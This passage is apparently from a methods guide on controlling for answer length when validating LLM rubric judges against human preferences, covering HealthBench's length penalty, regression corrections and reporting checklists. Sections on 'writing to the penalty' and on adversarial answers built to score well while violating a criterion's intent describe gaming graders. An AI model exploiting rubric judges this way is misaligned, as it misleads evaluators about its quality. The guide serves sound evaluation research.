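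The penalty may be too large for the longest answers. Across those eight models, raw HealthBench scores correlate with mean length at 0.88. If the adjustment removed the length effect exactly, the correlation would fall to about zero, but it falls to −0.69. This is mostly due to GPT-5.1, without which the correlation is 0.31. GPT-5.1's answers average 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's, which adds 7.9 points to its penalty, while its raw score is only 1.1 points higher. The benefit of extra text may level off at that length, while the penalty keeps growing at the same rate. Or GPT-5.1 may just be a weaker model, and eight averages are too few to tell which explanation is right.

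The adjustment can also change how much a training method seems to have achieved. The South Korean company Naver trained KMed-31B, a medical model, from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. With extended reasoning switched off, the models had these scores:

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
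| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

KMed-31B has the highest raw score on HealthBench Hard but falls to third after the length adjustment. Its gain over Gemma shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8 on HealthBench Hard and from 12.3 to 8.9 on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5 because of the length of Claude's answers, which averaged about 5,500 characters, judging by the gap between its raw and adjusted scores.

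Naver used OpenAI's coefficients but graded the answers with a different judge, GPT-5-mini. Extra text raises scores more when the judge gives more credit for near misses, so a coefficient estimated with one judge may be too small for another.

In a separate experiment, Naver compared two ways of turning a rubric into a training reward. The judge either marked each criterion separately, with the points added up, or read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating. The model trained on separate marks had the higher raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.2 to 50.5, but its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other model's. After adjustment for length, it scored 3.8 and the other model scored 31.9.

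A deduction of 52 points is hard to defend as an estimate of how many points the model gained from length, because it would mean that 93% of the model's points came from the length of its answers beyond 2,000 characters. The deduction makes more sense as a deterrent, and Naver did choose the overall rating for this stage of training, although it went back to marking each criterion separately in a later stage. But an analyst who wants to know how good the answers are needs an estimate of the length effect, and a penalty large enough to deter long answers may be a poor estimate.

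### Writing to the penalty

A fixed penalty deducts a set number of points for each unit of length. Developers who know the penalty can raise their scores by adding text that gains more points than the penalty deducts and cutting text that gains fewer.

The length penalty can be very small compared with the points a criterion carries. The haemophilia conversation from HealthBench has 25 positive points available, 8 of them for a specific dose of clotting factor. At the original HealthBench coefficient, adding a 200-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.3 of a point. A sentence with a 4% chance of earning those 8 points is therefore worth adding, unless a wrong dose triggers a deduction. The penalty discourages padding, which earns nothing, but does little to discourage guesses at heavily weighted criteria.

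OpenAI doesn't tell its models about the penalty in their prompts, but a developer designing a system for the benchmark can set length limits there. *MDIA* describes a system that passes each question through a series of language models that look up evidence, choose a medical specialty, reason about the case, write the answer and check it. The writing prompt sets a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a hard limit of 4,000.

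Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut the mean answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which lowers the length penalty under OpenAI's formula from 7.0 points to 2.3. The shorter answers would get a higher adjusted score if their raw score fell by less than 4.7 points.

OpenAI introduced the length penalty partly because needlessly long answers are less useful to clinicians, so a developer who raises the adjusted score by removing repetition is doing what the penalty was meant to encourage. The penalty becomes a problem when a developer removes a useful caution because the rubric gives too few points for it. The adjusted score rises in both cases, so someone has to read the removed text to tell them apart.

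Answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47, while the system scored 0.627 overall. The bonus for brevity could not have made up the difference, because even an empty answer gains only 0.059 on HealthBench Professional.

Short answers may have scored low because they left out things the rubric required, or because some prompts were both harder and more likely to get a short reply. Technical failures also produce short answers, since the system sends a one-line error message when a model repeatedly returns empty output. In the worst run, about 3.8% of outputs were blank, although some retries would have succeeded. Comparing scores by length therefore doesn't show that 2,000 characters is too short for a good answer. Asking the system for answers of different lengths to the same prompts would be a better test.

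The *MDIA* results also show how easily raw and adjusted scores get mixed up. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report a lead of 14.6 points over GPT-5.4 (62.7 versus 48.1). The 48.1 matches OpenAI's published adjusted score for GPT-5.4, whose raw score is 51.9. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco's scoring formula for the benchmark has no length term. If their 62.7 is a raw score, the lead is 10.8 points when both scores are raw and about 12.3 when both are adjusted.

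Length adjustment also affects the comparison with ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product that scored 59.0. If that score is adjusted and the 62.7 is not, the lead falls from 3.7 points to about 1.4. A validation should therefore report the raw score, the adjusted score and the mean length together.

### Regression to a common length

A regression estimates the price of length from the answers being graded. A common form is

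$$s_{ix} = \alpha_i + u_x + \beta\,(\ell_{ix}-\ell_0) + \varepsilon_{ix}$$

Here $s_{ix}$ is the raw score of system $i$ on prompt $x$, $\ell_{ix}$ is the length of its answer, and $\ell_0$ is the common length the analyst chose. $u_x$ measures how easy the prompt is, $\beta$ is the score gained per additional character, and $\varepsilon_{ix}$ is the residual. The length term is zero at $\ell_0$, so the system's length-adjusted rubric score is $\alpha_i$, its predicted score at that length on an average prompt.

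In a mixed-effects model, the prompt terms come from a shared distribution. The estimate for a prompt with few answers is therefore pulled towards the average, so one unusual answer affects it less. This is useful when some systems have no answer to some prompts.

The system terms $\alpha_i$ are essential because better systems may write more or less than weaker ones for unrelated reasons. On HealthBench Professional, the eight models' raw scores have a correlation of −0.49 with mean length, because the newest models are both better and fairly concise. A straight line through those eight averages falls by 2.9 points per 500 characters, so using it to adjust the scores would reward long answers, whereas OpenAI deducts 1.47 points per 500 characters. With a term for each system, the regression estimates whether a system scores higher when it writes more than usual for that prompt.

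Even then, $\beta$ may include the value of useful content, as the length coefficient in Arena's style control may.

The analyst can also estimate $\beta$ from a separate experiment. For their Chinese clinical benchmark, Zhao and colleagues tested two models at three lengths and applied the average slope, 0.058 per 1,000 characters, to the scores of ten models. This estimate doesn't rely on the ten models' usual response lengths, but applying it to all ten assumes that the other eight gain as much from length as the two tested models did.

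The two models' own slopes on the short cases differed, so the deduction for a model whose answers are 1,000 characters longer than the common length could range from 0.042 to 0.079. That difference of 0.037 is more than three times the gap between second and fourth place on the short cases. Recomputing the ranking with the lowest and highest slopes would show which positions depend on the choice of slope.

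The average slope is 2.9 points per 500 characters, almost the same as OpenAI's coefficient for the original HealthBench. The match is misleading because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter. If the extra content earned the same number of points in both languages, an adjustment per character that suits English answers would be too small for Chinese ones. Even within one benchmark, a system that answers in several languages may need a separate coefficient for each.

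The choice of common length can change the ranking only if systems have different slopes. With a shared slope, changing the length shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose one model gains 0.079 per 1,000 characters, another gains 0.042, and they have the same predicted score at 1,000 characters. The first leads by 0.037 at 2,000 characters and trails by about 0.02 at 500. The common length should be one that every system often produces, and the analyst should check whether the ranking holds at nearby lengths.

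### Subtracting a local average

Both corrections above assume that every additional character has the same effect. A local average drops this assumption. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, developed this approach for reward models. It treats a raw score as the sum of quality and a length effect:

$$s = q + b(\ell)$$

The function $b$ can have any smooth shape. If answers of every length are equally good on average, the average score at a given length differs from the overall average only because of $b$. The analyst can therefore adjust each answer's score by subtracting the average score of other answers of similar length and adding back the overall mean.

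Suppose three answers each have a raw score of 0.65 and the overall mean is 0.55. These numbers are invented:

| Characters | Raw score | Local average | Adjusted by local average | Adjusted by HealthBench Professional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 6,000 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

In this example, scores rise steeply with length up to 3,000 characters and then level off. The local average therefore deducts only 0.01 more from the longest answer than from the middle one, while the fixed penalty deducts 0.09 more.

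To adapt this to rubric scores, the analyst should first subtract each prompt's average score, as in the within-prompt correlation, and then compute the local averages from what remains. The subtraction is needed because prompts differ in difficulty.

Adjusting for length can also compare a system mainly with itself. Suppose one system writes nearly all the answers over 4,000 characters and scores 0.70 on average, while the other systems average 0.55. The local average for long answers is then about 0.70, and subtracting it removes the system's whole lead, even if the lead came from better medical advice. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract each system's average score before estimating the length curve, then use the curve to adjust the raw scores. This works only if each system's answers vary enough in length and the systems' length ranges overlap.

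Rubric scores also lose their ordinary meaning when they are adjusted for length. A raw score of 0.80 means that an answer earned 80% of the available points, but this is no longer true after an average is subtracted, and a perfect short answer can end up above 1. Subtracting an average matters little for a reward model's scores, which usually have no natural zero. Analysts should keep the raw rubric scores for questions such as whether a system meets a required standard.

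Ties need care with any of the three corrections. A five-item rubric gives many pairs the same raw score, and a deduction that rises with length breaks those ties in favour of the shorter answer. Suppose 20% of pairs tie and readers choose the longer answer in 65% of them. The adjusted scores match the votes in only 35% of these pairs, whereas each tie counted as half correct before the adjustment. Overall accuracy therefore falls by 3 percentage points, even though the judge's raw scores haven't changed. Treating pairs with equal raw scores as ties even after the adjustment would prevent this.

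The local average depends on which answers are in the set, so adding a new system can change the adjusted scores of all the others. A regression has the same problem, but a fixed penalty does not. The analyst can keep scores stable by estimating the curve once, from a fixed set of systems, and reusing it. But if a new system writes longer answers than any in that set, there are no answers of similar length to average, and its adjusted score will depend on how the analyst extends the curve.

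## Running the validation with controls

A validation with controls has seven steps. The analyst states the purpose, chooses the answer pairs, records length and formatting, computes raw agreement and the length-only baseline, fits a regression that includes length, tests edited pairs, and reports the results. The order matters because an analyst who makes these choices after seeing the votes can pick whichever version looks best.

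### Fixing the purpose, the rubric and the judge

The main result to report depends on what the rubric is for. If the rubric is meant to predict votes, the main result is raw agreement on ordinary pairs; if it is meant to measure content, it is agreement after controlling for length and formatting. If the rubric will serve as a training reward, results on edited pairs matter most, because training will produce answers unlike those in the original set. The analyst should also decide whether the scores will compare single answers or whole systems.

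The rubric, the judge model and the grading prompt should stay the same throughout the validation. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added background information and three sample essays to the rubrics that two LLMs used to mark student essays. For word choice on one essay question, GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with the human marks rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Validating one rubric with one judge therefore provides little evidence about an edited rubric or a different judge. If analysts revise the rubric after seeing the votes, they need to validate the new version on new pairs.

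A short trial on obviously good and bad answers can catch grading errors before anyone pays for human votes. Han and Kim (2026) ran such a trial with 30 invented items in *Agreement Without Alignment*. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it asks the user no follow-up questions, yet two of their five judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One of the two output a correct explanation of why the answer failed, followed by a passing verdict. Such errors matter for length because criteria that require something to be absent are often the only ones that penalize padding.

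### Choosing pairs with enough short winners

Pairs where readers prefer the shorter answer are especially informative, because a shared preference for length can't explain agreement on them. In the invented table of 1,000 pairs, there were 350 of these, and rubric scores matched readers' preferences on 38.6% of them, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 44%. A study of 100 pairs would have only about 35, and the interval would run from 22% to 55%.

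The analyst knows each pair's lengths and rubric scores before collecting votes, but not the winner, so it helps to include extra pairs in which the shorter answer has the higher rubric score. The invented table has 200 such pairs. If it had 500, and readers voted as before, the number of short winners would rise from 350 to about 470. Raw accuracy would be 70%, but weighting the two kinds of pair by their ordinary shares, 20% and 80%, would bring it back to 72%. The analyst has to score a random sample of ordinary pairs first to find those shares.

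Zhang and colleagues went further with *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 hard pairs. They looked for pairs in which the losing answer was much longer, had better formatting, or sounded more confident or professional. They could select pairs this way because they drew on existing preference collections, such as HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, in which the winners were already recorded.

Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The annotators worked from the prompt without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues then tested the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric written by the judge, and with the human-written one:

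| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven models tested this way, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with the models' own. Human evaluators also did better with the human-written rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, they chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with those rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini.

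In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total. A rubric like that would penalize a short, correct reply for omitting a total that can't be calculated without the rate.

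*RubricBench* is useful for comparing rubrics on difficult pairs, but its accuracies don't estimate accuracy in ordinary use, because overall accuracy depends on how often the longer or shorter answer wins. The rubric in the invented table would be 49% accurate on a set where the shorter answer wins 80% of the time, compared with 72% on the original mix. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 80% on that set and 35% on the original one.

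Reweighting can't turn the *RubricBench* figures into accuracies on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues discarded the easy pairs. The difference between human-written and model-written rubrics may also be smaller on ordinary pairs, where a mediocre rubric is more often good enough. The published results break accuracy down by subject, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from pairs with a long losing answer.

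### Recording features and counting agreements

For each answer, the analyst should record the number of words, headers, list items and bold phrases in the version the reader saw. If the website displayed a table but the LLM judge received rows of symbols, the reader and the judge didn't grade the same formatting, and the analyst should note the difference.

The first results are the raw agreement and the length-only baseline, 72% and 59% in the invented table. The analyst should also compare average scores within ranges of length, because a judge can rank short answers correctly and still score them all too low. In *DeepRepoQA*, LLM and human scores correlated at 0.983 for answers under 100 words, but the LLM scores averaged 4.85 points lower, compared with 1.16 points lower for answers of 100 to 300 words. If people rated a short and a medium answer equally, the LLM's scores for them would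 therefore tend to be nearly four points apart.

Another baseline is the same judge without the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) derived general rubrics from human preference data and tested whether they helped LLM judges predict new preferences. DeepSeek-V3 was right 68.6% of the time with the best rubrics and 67.8% with none. Kimi K2.5 was right 70.5% of the time with them and 70.3% without. Without this baseline, a reader could credit the rubric with accuracy that came almost entirely from the judge. These judges read the rubric and then chose a winner, so their own preferences had more influence than if software had added up points for each criterion.

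### The joint regression

The next step is a logistic regression that predicts the vote from the rubric score and length together. For two answers A and B in random order, let $R$ be +1 if A has the higher rubric score and −1 if B does. Let $L$ be +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The model is

$$P(\text{reader votes for A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(aR+bL)}}$$

The two coefficients follow directly from the invented table. In 800 pairs, the longer answer also has the higher rubric score, and readers chose it 585 times and rejected it 215 times. In the other 200, the higher-scoring answer is the shorter one, and readers chose it 135 times and the longer one 65 times. This gives

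$$a+b = \ln\frac{585}{215} \approx 1.00, \qquad a-b = \ln\frac{135}{65} \approx 0.73$$

The rubric coefficient $a$ is therefore about 0.87 and the length coefficient $b$ is about 0.14. With only the rubric in the model, its coefficient is ln(720/280), or 0.94. Adding length barely lowers it, so length alone can't explain why the rubric predicts votes. If length were the only thing the rubric and the votes shared, $a$ would be zero and $b$ would be 0.62.

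This looks much better for the rubric than its accuracies of 90% on long winners and 38.6% on short ones, although all the figures come from the same table. The accuracies measure how often the rubric agrees with the reader, given which answer the reader chose, while the regression predicts the reader's choice from the rubric scores and lengths. Readers chose the higher-scoring answer 73.1% of the time when it was the longer one and 67.5% when it was the shorter one, a difference of less than six percentage points.

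The accuracies are therefore more useful to the developer of a concise system, who wants to know whether the rubric will identify good short answers. In this example, it usually misses them. The regression is more useful for deciding whether the rubric adds information about votes once the lengths are known, and in this example it does.

If the analyst instead uses the vote and length to predict which answer has the higher rubric score, the vote's coefficient is again 0.87, but the length coefficient is 1.33. Among pairs with the same vote, the longer answer is far more likely to have the higher rubric score. The length coefficient in the original regression is only 0.14 partly because the rubric score already contains much of the information about length, so it is not evidence that readers or the rubric ignore length.

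How the analyst selected the pairs also affects the length coefficient. Suppose the set had equal numbers of long and short winners, with the accuracies still at 90% and 38.6%. The rubric coefficient would stay at 0.87, but the length coefficient would change from 0.14 to −0.48, as if readers disliked long answers. Selecting pairs by rubric score and length before the vote avoids this problem, because it doesn't change how readers vote on each kind of pair.

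A yes-or-no length term is also too crude for a final analysis. In the earlier example with large and small length gaps, both readers and the rubric favoured the longer answer more often when the gap was large. Even if this response to length were all they shared, the joint regression would give the rubric a coefficient of 0.30. The analyst should therefore enter the size of the length difference, perhaps with a curved term, and add the formatting differences as in style control. Using the difference in rubric scores instead of its sign keeps information about close pairs.

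### Controlling one ranking or both

When the validation compares rankings of systems, the analyst can control for length in the rubric scores, the human ratings, both or neither. The table below gives the correlations for two invented validations. The first is the earlier example, in which length correlates at 0.60 with the rubric scores and 0.70 with the human ratings. In the second, these correlations are 0.80 and 0.20, respectively.

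| Rubric scores | Human ratings | First validation | Second validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Controlled | Raw | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Raw | Controlled | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Controlled | Controlled | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The partial correlation controls both sides. To control only one, the analyst keeps its numerator but divides by the square root for that side alone. In the first validation, controlling only the rubric scores gives (0.70 − 0.42) / 0.80 = 0.35.

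In the first validation, both one-sided figures are lower than the fully controlled 0.49. If the analyst controls only the human ratings, the rubric scores still vary with length, and that variation acts as noise because the controlled ratings no longer vary with it. An analyst who saw the correlation fall from 0.70 to 0.39 would overestimate how much of the agreement came from length.

The second validation is more misleading. Controlling only the human ratings for length lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45, which makes the rubric look worse, but controlling the rubric scores as well raises it to 0.75. The rubric captures much of what people value, but its large reward for length hides this. An analyst who saw only the 0.45 might discard criteria that just needed a length correction.

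It is easy to control only one side of the comparison by accident. Arena's default text ranking is style-controlled, so comparing it with raw rubric scores controls only the human side. Comparing HealthBench's length-adjusted scores with raw votes controls only the rubric side.

A one-sided comparison can still be useful. If a company plans to publish raw rubric scores, their correlation with style-controlled ratings shows how well those scores rank systems by human preference apart from style. But the drop from the raw correlation doesn't measure how much length inflated the agreement. The analyst should report all four figures and control for the same length and formatting features on both sides.

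### Edited pairs and deliberate attacks

A regression can't separate padding from useful detail, so the analyst also needs edited answers. To test only the rubric, the analyst can regrade padded answers or the RM-Bench style variants without collecting new votes. Testing human preference requires new readers to judge the edited pairs, as in the legal length inversion.

False agreement is most likely among the 585 invented pairs in which readers preferred the longer answer and the rubric also scored it higher. Suppose an editor takes 100 of these pairs and removes repetition, unrequested material and decorative formatting from the longer answer, but keeps every useful statement. In 70 pairs, new readers still prefer that answer and the rubric still scores it higher. New readers sometimes disagree with the original ones even when nothing has been edited, so padding may not have caused all of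 the other 30 agreements. The analyst therefore also collects new votes on 100 unedited pairs, and the longer answer comes out ahead on both measures in 82.

The editing therefore reduced agreements by 12 per 100 pairs, or about 70 of the 585. The 95% interval for this reduction is about 0 to 24 per 100 pairs, so a real study would need more pairs to establish even this fairly large effect.

Ordinary answers also can't show what happens when a model learns to exploit the rubric. Roy and colleagues tested this by having one LLM write 500 answers per criterion, each designed to score well while violating the criterion's intent. One of its strategies was to prioritize format over content. They counted an attack as successful if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another LLM confirmed the violation. Against the original rubrics, 46.4% of attacks succeeded. After the researchers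 rewrote the criteria, for example by stating what should not earn credit or by capping the score, the rate fell to 36.0%.

Accuracy at predicting human preferences was almost the same before and after the rewriting (65.0% and 64.9%), so a normal validation would have missed the improvement. The attack rates are approximate. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, and a majority of them agreed with 16 of the 22 violations the LLM had flagged. A low rate may also mean a rubric rarely applies. The criteria from the rubric source with the lowest rate, about 30%, applied to only 3% of prompts on one dataset.

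Roy and colleagues' other fix was to keep only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% on pairs they had not used to select the criteria. They give length and brevity as examples of criteria that can distinguish the answers in many pairs but score the preferred one higher only about half the time. Dropping a brevity criterion for that reason makes sense when predicting votes. In a training reward, though, dropping it could remove the only penalty for padding, so the analyst should check the edited pairs first.

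### Agreement among LLM judges

A panel of LLM judges may agree because its members share a preference for length, so high agreement within the panel can't replace human votes. In the main experiment of *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested whether clearer rubrics would make judges agree more with people as well as with each other. They found the criteria on which five judges disagreed most and had an LLM rewrite them, without using any human ratings.

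After the rewriting, agreement among the judges on a set of news summaries rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters. Kendall's correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other criteria hardly changed agreement among the judges but gave slightly higher agreement with the experts, though chance could explain that difference. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting did not clearly change either kind of agreement.

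Han and Kim suggest that an LLM can make an ambiguous criterion clear by choosing a reading that the human annotators didn't have in mind. They recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria and a small set of human ratings to decide what those criteria should mean. Their experiment didn't measure length, but the same problem could arise if the LLM rewrote "thorough" to mean "covers many points".

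Errors shared by LLM judges can be extreme. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges each gave exactly the human label in only 4.0% of cases when rating the depth of dialogues. On another dataset, the LLM judges agreed with people much more closely on the verbosity of answers (weighted kappas of at least 0.58) than on their correctness (0.18 to 0.30). A high average over several criteria could hide such a difference.

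The analyst should check agreement between LLM judges and people separately for each kind of criterion, because it can vary widely. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five LLMs and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, agreement between LLMs and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

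### Dependent votes and late choices

Votes on the same prompt are not independent, because the prompt affects all of them. If a question needs a long answer, readers will tend to favour the longer one in every pair for that question. Treating the votes as separate evidence makes the intervals too narrow. For equal numbers of votes per prompt, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor of

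$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of votes per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. Suppose the 1,000 invented votes come from 100 prompts with ten votes each, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The factor is then 2.8, so the 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. The margin of error around the 72% agreement grows from 2.8 to 4.7 points.

The usual solution is to resample whole prompts, with all their votes, and repeat the analysis on each new sample. Han and Kim resampled whole articles and conversations. Their 400 news summaries came from only 25 articles, so resampling individual summaries would have exaggerated how much evidence they had. If each reader judges many pairs, the analyst should resample readers as well.

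Choosing the controls after seeing the results can exaggerate the rubric's agreement with people. An analyst might measure length in words, tokens or the logarithm of words, include formatting or leave it out, and drop ties or count them as half. These choices allow twelve analyses, and the analyst could report only the one with the highest agreement. To prevent this, the analyst should write down the main analysis before collecting votes and present the others as checks.

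Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests in a dated protocol before they ran the evaluation. They had nine main comparisons, so they used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. On the medical conversations, agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 after the rewriting, with an unadjusted interval of −0.043 to −0.003. The adjusted p-value was 0.155, so they didn't report a significant decrease. They also listed every change to the plan with its date and reason, including one relaxed pass rule for the trial items. They kept the protocol in their own file rather than a public registry, so outsiders can be less sure of when it was written.

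### Reporting checklist

Han and Kim follow a published checklist by Rao and Callison-Burch that covers the rating scale, the treatment of ties and abstentions, and the level at which the analyst combines scores. A validation that controls for length should report those items along with:

- the purpose of the rubric score, and the exact rubric, judge and grading prompt
- the source of the pairs, any selection rules or weights, and the number of short winners
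- the definitions of the length and formatting measures
- raw agreement, the length-only baseline, agreement between people, and the judge's accuracy without the rubric
- accuracy for long and short winners separately
- the joint regression, or all four correlations if the validation compares systems
- results on edited pairs and on their unedited controls
- intervals that allow for several votes on the same prompt
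- the date of the analysis plan and every later change to it
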